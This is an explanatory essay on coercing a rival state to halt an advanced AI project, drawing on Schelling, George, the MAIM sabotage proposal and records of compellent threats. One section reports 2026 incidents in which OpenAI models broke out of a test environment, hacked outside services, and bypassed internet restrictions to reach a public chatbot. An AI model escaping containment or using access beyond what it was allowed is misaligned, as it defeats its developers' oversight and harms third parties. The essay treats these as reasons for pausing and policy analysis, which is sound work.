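# Compelling a rival to halt an advanced AI project already under way

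## Compelling, deterring and disabling a rival's project

Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make an actor do something or stop something it is already doing. The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no obvious counterpart to "deterrence", the use of threats to keep an actor from doing something it has not yet done. His cases included Soviet missiles in Cuba and the bombing of North Vietnam. He thought that compelling is usually harder than deterring. Some strategists expect states to threaten one another's most ambitious artificial intelligence (AI) projects. If a project has already begun, a threat is too late to deter it, but the threatening state can still make a halt demand, which is a demand, backed by a threat, that a rival stop specified AI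 work already under way. The state could also disable the project without making any demand, which would be neither compellence nor deterrence.

### Threats and brute force

Brute force means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, contrasted it with coercion, which covers both deterrence and compellence. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it to overcome an enemy's strength. Coercion works through what the enemy wants and fears, and a threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out. The enemy therefore has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it.

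Schelling illustrates deterrence and compellence with a car in the road. If I park across your path, I deter you from driving on. I need do nothing more, and you decide whether to collide. To compel me to move, you have to drive at me too fast to stop, but still leave me enough time to start my engine and get out of the way, which is clearly harder. If you had a bulldozer, you wouldn't need a threat, because you could push my car aside whether or not I agreed.

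The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the same thing between states. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against installing missiles on the island, and this deterrent threat failed. Once the missiles were there, delay favoured the Soviets, who could simply leave them in place. President Kennedy had to act first, and he sent the navy to blockade Cuba, knowing that more violent action could follow. An air strike that destroyed every launcher would have been brute force. The blockade could not itself remove the missiles, and it worked as compellence because Soviet leaders chose to turn their ships round and later to take the missiles home.

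The two kinds of threat differ first in who must act. A deterring state makes its threat and waits for the other side to act. A compelling state usually has to act first, often by starting to inflict the harm, because this is often the only way to show that it is committed. It must then be able to endure the consequences of its own action until the pressure works. Schelling admired the Cuban blockade because it partly avoided this burden. Once the ships were in position, the navy could wait, and Moscow had to make the next decision.

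Deterring and compelling also differ in who decides the timing. A state that lays mines to deter an enemy hopes they never explode, and the enemy determines when they do by crossing the line. A state that compels has to set the date itself. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," Schelling wrote. An attacker who relies on brute force also has a timetable, but has every reason to keep it secret.

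Deterrence, compellence and brute force also differ in when the harm ends. Under deterrence, harm begins only if the rival commits the forbidden act. Under compellence, it often continues until the rival gives way, and it must then stop, or the rival has no reason to give way. Every threat therefore needs an assurance, a promise not to harm or exploit a rival that complies. A deterring state demonstrates this promise daily by not attacking, whereas a compelling state asks its rival to make a concession with only its word that it will not then demand another. Brute force involves no such promise and ends when the attacker has finished, whatever the victim does.

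Schelling put a demand to stop nearer to compellence than to deterrence, although it can look like deterrence because the rival need only refrain from something. The rival has to change what it is doing, and the coercing state has to set a deadline and may have to apply pressure at once instead of holding it in reserve. His examples of such activities include overflights, blockades and the holding of prisoners, and a training run (the months of computation that produce a large AI model) would fit among them.

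Threats also differ in what they put at risk. A state threatens denial when it threatens to make the rival's project fail, for example by repeatedly cutting a data centre's power until training becomes impossible. Punishment is a threat of harm beyond the loss of the project. Sanctions on the rival's banks would be punishment even if the data centre kept running undisturbed. Denial is easy to confuse with brute force because both may involve the same act of disabling the project, but a threat of denial leaves the rival a choice.

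Even professionals confuse these terms. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, reported that a draft of American joint doctrine used "compellence" to mean what Schelling called brute force.

### George's forms of coercive diplomacy

Schelling explained how compellence works, and the political scientist Alexander George is the usual guide to the forms it takes in practice. In their 1994 collection of case studies, *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons used "coercive diplomacy" for efforts to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action already begun. They used "blackmail" for threats meant to make a victim hand over something of value. George also wanted room for offers alongside threats, and he thought the word "compellence" tended to hide the offers.

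He distinguished four forms by how much the coercing state makes explicit. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, briefly defines each.

- In the **try-and-see approach** a state makes a demand without an explicit threat or time limit. It takes one step and waits to see whether that is enough before taking another. George's example is the Clinton administration in early 1993, which pressed the warring parties in Bosnia to let aid through and accept a peace plan while merely alluding to air power.
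- In the **gradual turning of the screw** the state announces from the start that pressure will rise, then raises it step by step. There is a threat but little urgency.
- A **tacit ultimatum** has a demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment, but the state leaves at least one of them implicit. Troop movements, for example, may tell the opponent that time is short without anyone naming a date.
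- A **full ultimatum** states the demand, the time limit and the threat outright.

George and Simons warned against ranking these forms of coercion by effectiveness. An ultimatum is the starkest form, but whether it works depends on what the state demands and how much each side cares about the outcome. Governments also often move from one form to another without quite deciding to.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

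The best-known proposal for using such threats against AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states can deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

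The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons its rivals could not counter. For instance, it might learn to locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or build an effective missile defence. Nuclear deterrence would then no longer protect other states.

The route that most worries *Superintelligence Strategy* is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The paper illustrates the scale with an AI researcher that works at a hundred times human speed and is copied ten thousand times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper also argues that a state that started a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

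Both outcomes are bad for a rival, because it would be at the mercy of a builder that kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if the builder lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any major power would take action.

The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders.

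The means of attack form an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Most of the ladder is denial, with punishment only at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues want every major power to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

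If all this is right, a state considering a bid for dominance must expect its rivals to cripple the project before completion, and so it should not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default situation and say it requires no treaty, only a shared understanding of the facts. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the claim in response to critics, some of whom doubt that the threat has clear red lines (stated thresholds meant to trigger a response when crossed) or that losing a project is enough to frighten a determined state. The paper also clarifies that MAIM relies on pre-emption, with states disrupting a project when it looks like an imminent threat, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

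The proposal is partly deterrence. A threat meant to keep a state from starting a recursion fits Schelling's definition well. But Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed eventually at superintelligence were already under way. A threat meant to end one of those is compellence, which requires the threatening state to make an awkward first move and set a deadline. Pre-emption carried out without offering the rival a way to avoid it is brute force. Calling all of this "deterrence", as the proposal does, makes the harder parts look easier than they are.

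Writers disagree over labels here too. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for dominance, which they consider the real aggression. Levy had foreseen this sort of dispute. He objected to George's limiting coercive diplomacy to "defensive" uses because the parties will never agree about who is defending. Schelling's broader term has the advantage that one can use it without settling that question.

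### The same sabotage, used three ways

Schelling observed that the difference between coercion and brute force lies as often in the intent as in the means used. One of his examples is prison. If its purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, it succeeds by locking up many of them, but if its purpose is to deter crime, it succeeds when few people have to be locked up.

Sabotage of a running AI project has the same ambiguity. A state that only wants to delay its rival can corrupt the training run and say nothing. This is brute force, which, as Schelling argued, can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a rival whose run collapses may be able to repair the damage and resume. Sabotage also cannot get inspectors into the building, because the rival has to decide to admit them.

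The state might instead continue the sabotage and offer to stop when the rival complies, which turns the sabotage into compellence. The rival must then know that the faults are deliberate and what would end them. The harm must also be something the state can stop, such as repeated power cuts. Deleting the only copy of a model does not qualify because the harm is already complete, although the state could still threaten whatever the rival builds next.

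In a third use, the state does limited damage to deter the rival from taking the next step, by showing that it will do worse if the rival goes ahead. George called this the exemplary use of force, meaning just enough force to make a larger threat believable. The action can be very small. In Laos in April 1961, Kennedy merely ordered American "civilian advisers" to put on their uniforms. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe early escalation as a message that a rival has crossed a line.

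Secrecy helps a government disable a rival's project but makes it harder to deter or compel the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable enough that a deliberate fault can pass for an accident. A rival that believes it has had an accident will fix the fault and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on anyone's identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. That seems right for a government deciding whether to begin a project. It does not help with a project already under way, because a government cannot end the attacks by giving in to an attacker it cannot identify. The attacker would have to admit responsibility, at least in private.

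The purpose of open sabotage can also be unclear. George noted that when a state doesn't say whether a strike is a reprisal or a warning of more to come, historians have trouble working out its purpose. The victim's leaders would have hours rather than decades to interpret the strike, and could easily mistake a warning for the start of a campaign to destroy everything they have.

### An invented case

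State A discovers that state B is three months into a large training run, which A believes is a step towards superintelligence. Here are five things A could do.

1. A tells B that it will disable any data centre where AI systems begin to design their successors without human researchers. B has not done this, so the move is deterrence. B chooses the moment, if it ever comes, and A can wait.
2. A gives B fourteen days to end the run and says that otherwise it will shut B's banks out of A's financial system. This is compellence, in the form of a full ultimatum. The threat is one of punishment, because the data centre itself is in no danger.
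3. A's hackers corrupt the half-trained model, and A says nothing. This is brute force.
4. A cuts the data centre's cooling for an hour, tells B that it did so, and announces that the outages will grow longer each week until the run ends. This is compellence again, now by denial, and a gradual turning of the screw.
5. A destroys the data centre with missiles and tells B that any replacement will meet the same end. Against the present run this is brute force. Against the next one it is deterrence.

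As the missile strike shows, the categories sort actions by purpose, and one event can serve two purposes. The category that applies can also change as events unfold. If B's engineers find the corruption in the third case, B learns that it has an enemy but not what the enemy wants, and its natural response is to restart from a saved copy behind better defences. If A keeps wrecking new runs, B may eventually conclude that starting another is pointless. A would then have deterred B by repeated sabotage, without ever making a threat. Schelling accepted that the line between deterring and compelling may disappear once an engagement is under way.

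Another difficulty with the cooling outages is that harm which coerces people at one level of decision may be only a practical obstacle at another, as Schelling pointed out. In his example, the bombs of 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but Churchill's government saw them as a cause of lost working hours. If a private company runs B's data centre, its managers might want to give in after the second outage, while B's government treats the outages as a repair problem and sends generators.

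If B knew what A would accept, it could comply with the ultimatum, or end the outages, within a day. A might be satisfied if B switched off this one training run, or it might also expect B to delete the half-trained model and leave the chips idle. A would have to decide which before sending the first message.

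## What a demand to halt AI work would ask for

A frontier AI project, one that builds the most capable models of its day, involves several kinds of work at once. Construction crews build data centres. In large training runs, models learn from enormous collections of text and other data. Models then go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt tasks and the training process rewards success. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, do part of the research. The company uses new models internally and later offers them to the public. State B could stop any of these activities and continue the rest, so a bare demand to "halt the project" would leave it unclear which ones State B must stop.

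### The parts of an AI project

| Part | What stopping means | How fast | How easily it restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre construction | Builders leave the site and chip deliveries cease | Days for the building work, longer for orders already placed | Slowly, and nobody can recover the lost building time |
| Large training runs | The chips stop computing and the last saved copy of the model stays in storage | Hours | Within days, from the saved copy |
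| Reinforcement learning | The model stops practising tasks | Hours | Within days, from the saved copy |
| Research by AI agents | Operators cut the agents off from chips and tools | At once in a company's own clusters, slowly or never where copies run elsewhere | At once |
| Internal use | The company withdraws its staff's access | At once | At once |
| Public deployment | The company turns off its service | Hours | Within days |

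Companies showed in 2026 how fast they can withdraw agents, internal access and public services. The other speeds are rough estimates, and the estimate for construction is the least certain.

Most of this work is computation, which a company can stop quickly and restart almost as quickly. That makes a halt easier for B to accept, because B gives up little by trying it, but also less valuable to A. A halt to construction has a more lasting effect, because a data centre that B doesn't build this year will still be missing next year. Outside powers can also interfere with the supply of chips for data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

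What A can reasonably ask also depends on how many chips the banned work needs. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what governments would need to restrain AI development. He notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few. A ban on large training runs therefore covers a limited number of very big buildings. A ban on research by AI agents is much harder to enforce, because agents are finished models that could run almost anywhere.

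For this reason, the rules Barnett describes concentrate on training. States would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation and gather all but the smaller clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips as factories produced them, and restrict research that would let people build strong models with less computation. People could keep using existing models. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off the chips as a last resort, but they would then lose the economic benefits of those models. Barnett had an international agreement in mind, but A could put much the same text in a demand.

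### What a halt leaves behind

If B stopped everything in the table, it would still have the models it had already trained. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run it. Barnett puts the weights of the best openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many machines and saves more along the way. If A demanded that B delete its half-trained model, B could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, since Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

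A has a reason to make its demand early. If B halts before it has a model that can automate AI research, A only has to keep large training runs from restarting. Once B has such a model, A has to worry about every small cluster that could run it.

B would also keep its algorithms, the methods that determine how much computation a given ability requires. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, the same training would take about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two. At the fastest, 1,700 would be enough after one year. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to keep falling to have the same effect, and eventually the permitted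 clusters would be big enough to train the model.

Researchers also remember what they have learned and can keep thinking while the machines are off. Barnett expects that a halt of more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, and suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work. This is easier because fairly few people can yet advance the frontier of AI. But B would probably find interviews with its scientists more intrusive than an order to cut the power.

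These leftovers make up much of B's residual value, meaning what B still has after complying. The more B keeps, the less it loses by giving in, which helps A. But B could also get back to where it was sooner if the arrangement broke down.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026. In July, it described a small case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had allowed limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, but paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

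A more serious incident in July led to a larger pause. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

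OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model with unusually strong hacking abilities, stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and the company gave safety research priority in the move. OpenAI said these measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restarted the large RL run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

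The September pause was wider. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company spotted the problem on 20 September and restarted training and internal use on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. It did not announce the restart until 23 October. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, without a live internet connection, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

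Some AI agents kept working during the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its defences, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments before training resumed. This was a sensible use of a pause, but if B had promised A a halt and A's spies saw teams of agents searching for unknown software flaws, B would struggle to persuade A that this was safety work. A therefore has to specify in its demand which safety research B may continue.

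OpenAI also delayed Astra's release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Delaying a release keeps a model from the public, but the developer still has it.

The pauses show that a large developer can halt one kind of work within days while continuing others. They are weaker evidence about long halts, since the pauses of training lasted only weeks and OpenAI always expected to resume. They show nothing about coercion, because OpenAI stopped for its own reasons and decided for itself what to stop and when it was satisfied. A company that stops to fix its own security problem also gets better security, whereas B would be stopping because A was afraid of it.

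### Who has to obey

A would address its demand to B's government, but the people who can switch off the training run may work for a company. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the United States and China as unified decision-makers but admits this fits China better. In the United States, many private companies make the important decisions about AI development. Delaney expects the US government to take more control if China starts sabotaging American projects. That may be right, but a government that decides to give in still needs the power to make its companies comply.

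The American government tested such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. On the government's account, officials had first asked the company to block a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and issued the order only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models shared.

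The government got what it demanded within hours, but on disputed legal grounds. It relied on export-control law, which usually governs goods and technical information leaving the country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls two of the department's steps novel: treating an AI model as an item covered by those controls, and treating remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also disputed the order's reach, because the letter named whole models instead of particular dangerous outputs. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

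The order did not last long enough to settle the matter. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model merely because the government had asked (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

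A foreign demand to halt AI work would need to go further than the June order, which stopped people from using finished models but did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. A company that trains a model in its own data centre exports nothing obvious, apart from what its foreign employees learn, so a government that wanted to end the run would probably need another law. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has publicised a July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Ensuring that companies can stop a model is different from giving the government authority to order an end to training.

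A government without such authority would have to rely on its companies' goodwill, and companies can change their minds. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Bargaining would also be harder if B's government lacked clear legal authority to stop the company. It might truthfully say that it cannot order a halt, and A might take this for an excuse. Or it might have the power and deny it to gain time. If A knows that B's law is unclear, it could first ask for something B's government plainly controls, such as export permits or the electricity supply to new sites, but these would only partly substitute for ending the run.

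### "Stop" and "go no further"

A can demand that B stop a training run, which is compellence, or that B go no further than some point it has not yet reached. The second demand resembles deterrence even though the project is running, because B can comply for now by carrying on as it is. A can state its threat and wait, and B's leaders do not have to explain a visible retreat at home.

A threat can deter an AI project only while the forbidden point is still ahead of it. Suppose A announces in January that it will sabotage any training run more than twice as large as B's biggest so far. B has no such run, so the threat is deterrence. Now suppose A waits until July to make the same announcement, and B began a run three times as large in June. A is now ordering B to shut down a run already under way. The baseline, the situation from which both sides judge who is changing what, moved while A was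 deciding. B also has a reason to move it deliberately, because if it hears that A is about to forbid anything larger than existing runs, it can gain by starting a larger run first.

A demand not to cross a line can amount to a demand to stop, even if the project hasn't reached the line yet. AI projects are often already moving toward the line, so B has to stop before reaching it in order to comply. If B's normal research will take it over A's line in four months, "go no further" means "stop within four months", and A has made a compellent demand with a deadline, whether or not it meant to.

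If A draws the line ahead of B's present position, A also concedes that B may keep what it has and advance as far as the line. If A thinks B's current model is already too dangerous, A cannot turn its demand into deterrence by rewording the demand.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Intelligence recursion, the fully autonomous AI research that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, looks like a good place to draw a line that a running project has not yet crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from present practice, in which AI systems assist human researchers. B could then keep its data centres and even its research agents, and would only have to avoid handing the whole process over to them. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would clearly be justified to disrupt a rival state's project if a huge fleet of AIs there were designing the next generation by themselves.

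David Abecassis disagreed in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he judged the sabotage proposal by the usual conditions for successful deterrence. Two of these are that the rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line and that the deterring state can see when the rival crosses it. He thought recursion was about as late as anyone could draw the line. An acceptable activity, such as letting AI write software by itself, might be only a short step from a decisive weapon. Some people expect recursion to run too fast for a rival to identify and respond to it.

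Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time. The disagreement is partly empirical, and nobody has yet seen a full recursion. But A can use only the time left after its intelligence services have noticed the change and its leaders have agreed on a response. For instance, a six-month recursion might leave A two months, and a six-week one might leave it no time.

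Even if a recursion were slow, gradual progress would be a problem. Models already speed up AI research, and Abecassis expects the speed-up to grow smoothly. He compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Suppose people at B's leading company approve every experiment this year, half of them next year and a tenth the year after. By then the research might be autonomous for practical purposes, yet A would struggle to name the day B crossed the line. Delaney describes a state using the same tactic with hardware, slowly enlarging its computing capacity and its training runs so that its rival never sees a sudden jump. Ordinary commercial progress produces the same pattern, even if the state doesn't intend it.

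A could draw the line a little earlier, at models able to do such research, even if no one has used them for it. Abecassis thinks this fails too, because abilities are hard to predict and separate. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can add abilities after training by giving a model better tools. B could therefore cross the line by accident, perhaps without knowing it, and a threat does little to deter a government that cannot tell when it is about to break the rule.

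Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not depend on precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The law also relies on loose words such as "reasonable" and still restrains people. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, and that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. A rival would not learn much from a threat against "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which has no agreed definition. They want rivals to start with a rough line such as recursion and clarify it in continuing talks.

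These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they fit AI imperfectly. A state can easily stay well away from wrecking the American power grid, because its ordinary business doesn't require it to come close. An AI company approaches recursion by doing more of what it already does, so staying well away would mean giving up some of its most productive research. Vagueness is an even bigger problem in a demand to stop. A government that is unsure where a line lies can choose to be cautious, but if A is already cutting the power to B's data centre, B has to know which systems to switch off to end the cuts. Its engineers could not work that out from a demand for "less autonomous research".

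Abecassis would instead draw the lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in the large data centres that frontier training requires. Outsiders can watch these more easily. Barnett points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But chips are spreading to more places, and he expects that to be difficult to reverse. An early line would also delay useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Abecassis accepts this, since he wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, but think that states would need inspections and other transparency measures to commit to them credibly.

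An early line also has a drawback when a project is already under way, because the project may have passed it. B already has its data centre and chips, so if A forbids any large concentration of computing power, B must dismantle something, which is a demanding form of compellence. A could instead forbid clusters larger than B's largest today, or new deliveries of advanced chips. That would still be mostly deterrence, and A could watch for violations long before a recursion began. But B's current training run could continue, and better algorithms would let B do more each year with the chips it had. To end the current run, A would have to make a separate demand naming that run, and B would have to act on it.

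## Is stopping a rival harder than preventing it from starting?

Schelling's view that compelling a rival is usually harder than deterring one became conventional wisdom among strategists. Sechser (2011) called this wide acceptance curious in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, because little research supported the view. He searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but four with "compellence" or "compellent".

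The claim can mean two things. Starting a project might make a government harder to influence, or the governments that start projects might be the stubborn ones, which would have been just as hard to influence beforehand. State A would find B difficult to influence in both cases, but only in the first would A's waiting have made it more difficult.

### Schelling's premises

Schelling's case rests on five premises, each partly a matter of logic and partly a matter of fact.

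1. The coercing state has to act first. That much is logic, since a running project otherwise keeps running. It is an empirical claim that having to move first makes a threat less believable.
2. The demand needs a date. That is logic too. Whether the coercing state must announce the date is empirical, and Sechser found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline.
3. Compliance is a visible retreat. A deterred government can say it never meant to act, but a compelled one has to change course. The change is part of the definition. Whether outsiders notice it, and whether leaders mind, are empirical questions.
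4. The rival has to know how much is enough. Logically, this is true of any threat. But "stay where you are" describes a position the rival already occupies, and "go back" leaves open how far. How often this confuses anyone is empirical.
5. The rival has to trust that the pressure will then end. Every threat depends on such a promise, so the logic doesn't separate the two kinds. Schelling's claim that a compelling state's promise is harder to believe is empirical.

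The logical parts of the argument show that a state has more to arrange when it tries to stop a rival's project than when it tries to prevent one from starting. They don't show how much the extra work lowers its chance of success, because the state might act first, set a deadline and find that its rival gives way at once.

Sechser lists further reasons from later scholars, which are also empirical claims. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites more demands. Robert Art thought that compellence stirs stronger passions because it humiliates its target. Others pointed to the psychological finding that people resist losing what they already have. These arguments make Schelling's claim plausible, but only the record of actual threats could show whether compellence is harder than deterrence, and by how much.

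### The record of compellent threats

Sechser built the largest collection of such threats for this purpose. He searched existing crisis datasets, case studies and histories for episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo, and threatened military force if it refused. He found 210 between 1918 and 2001.

Sechser's rules are strict about what counts as a change. In 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had already decided to cross, so some scholars call the warning compellent. Sechser left it out because American troops had not yet moved. By the same rule, he would leave out a demand that B "go no further" than its present AI models, but include a demand to end a training run in progress if A backed it with a threat of missile strikes. A threat to B's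 banks would not qualify, because it involves no military force.

Sechser counted a threat as successful if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. This happened in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. He treated partial compliance as failure, but a threat could still count as successful if the coercing state used some force before the target complied.

For comparison, he cited two studies of deterrence. Paul Huth (1988) found that deterrent threats worked about 59 percent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic (2002) found a rate of 50 percent for threats among great powers. Both rates are higher than 41.4 percent, as Schelling would have predicted, but Sechser called the comparison tentative. Huth and Danilovic studied extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to defend someone else, whereas A would be trying to protect itself.

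Petersen compared the two kinds of threat in a single 1986 study and found that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed. His compellence data covered 58 episodes between 1848 and 1973. But Sechser pointed out that Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, although many attackers demand nothing first. For instance, Petersen recorded a failed threat when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, even though they had made no demand. Counting such attacks as failures makes compellence look less successful than it was.

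Petersen also treated a fait accompli as a compellent threat. He listed the Soviet Union as the compelling side in the Cuban missile crisis because it had tried to change the status quo by installing missiles. Sechser objected that the Soviets had demanded nothing, and that a state that has already taken what it wants is deterring others from taking it back. It is harder to tell which way this second practice biases the result, because a fait accompli can succeed or fail.

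*The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, a 2003 book of case studies edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, examines American attempts to change an opponent's behaviour through threats or limited force. The cases cover Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, North Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Iraq and the response to terrorism. At a briefing summarised by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Art said that these attempts had met their policy objective only 20 percent of the time. Norton's (2004) review of the book gives its overall finding as failure two times out of three.

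With so few cases, either number could easily change. The institute counted at least eight American attempts since the end of the Cold War. If there were exactly eight, reclassifying one would move the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and several are open to dispute. In Haiti, General Cédras gave way only after he had confirmation that an invasion force was on its way. Norton asks whether this was coercive diplomacy succeeding at the last minute or a very short war. Robert Gallucci, who had worked on the American negotiations with North Korea, told the briefing that the book was wrong to class those negotiations as a failure.

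Some failed threats may also have been insincere. Art acknowledged that leaders sometimes threaten an opponent to convince their own public that they have tried everything before going to war. If the opponent refuses, these leaders lose nothing they expected to gain. Sechser kept possibly insincere threats in his data because their insincerity is often obvious only afterwards. That seems right for explaining how targets respond, but it means the 41 percent success rate partly reflects threats that nobody expected to work.

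These disagreements are common in the field. Bratton, in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, complains that authors make up their own definitions of success and reach contrasting findings about the same cases. This literature does not provide a single number for A's chances.

### Nuclear-armed coercers

The states most likely to fight over advanced AI have nuclear weapons, which might give their demands more weight. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this with Sechser's data in *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining. They counted each coercing state separately, which turned the 210 episodes into 242 pairs of coercer and target. They also defined success more strictly: the target had to meet every demand without the coercer using any force. Only about 30 percent of all threats succeeded by this definition.

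Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20 percent of their attempts and other states in 32 percent. When only the coercing state had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After adjusting for factors such as conventional strength and the importance of the issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that having nuclear weapons lowered the chance of success from 41 to 29 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They therefore concluded that nuclear weapons don't help, without claiming that they do harm. This conclusion held when they relaxed the definition of success to allow limited force or partial compliance.

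They give three reasons. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory or hostages, which coercing states often want. Using nuclear weapons would do the coercing state enormous diplomatic and political harm. And that state's survival is rarely at stake, so its opponent doubts that it would accept that harm.

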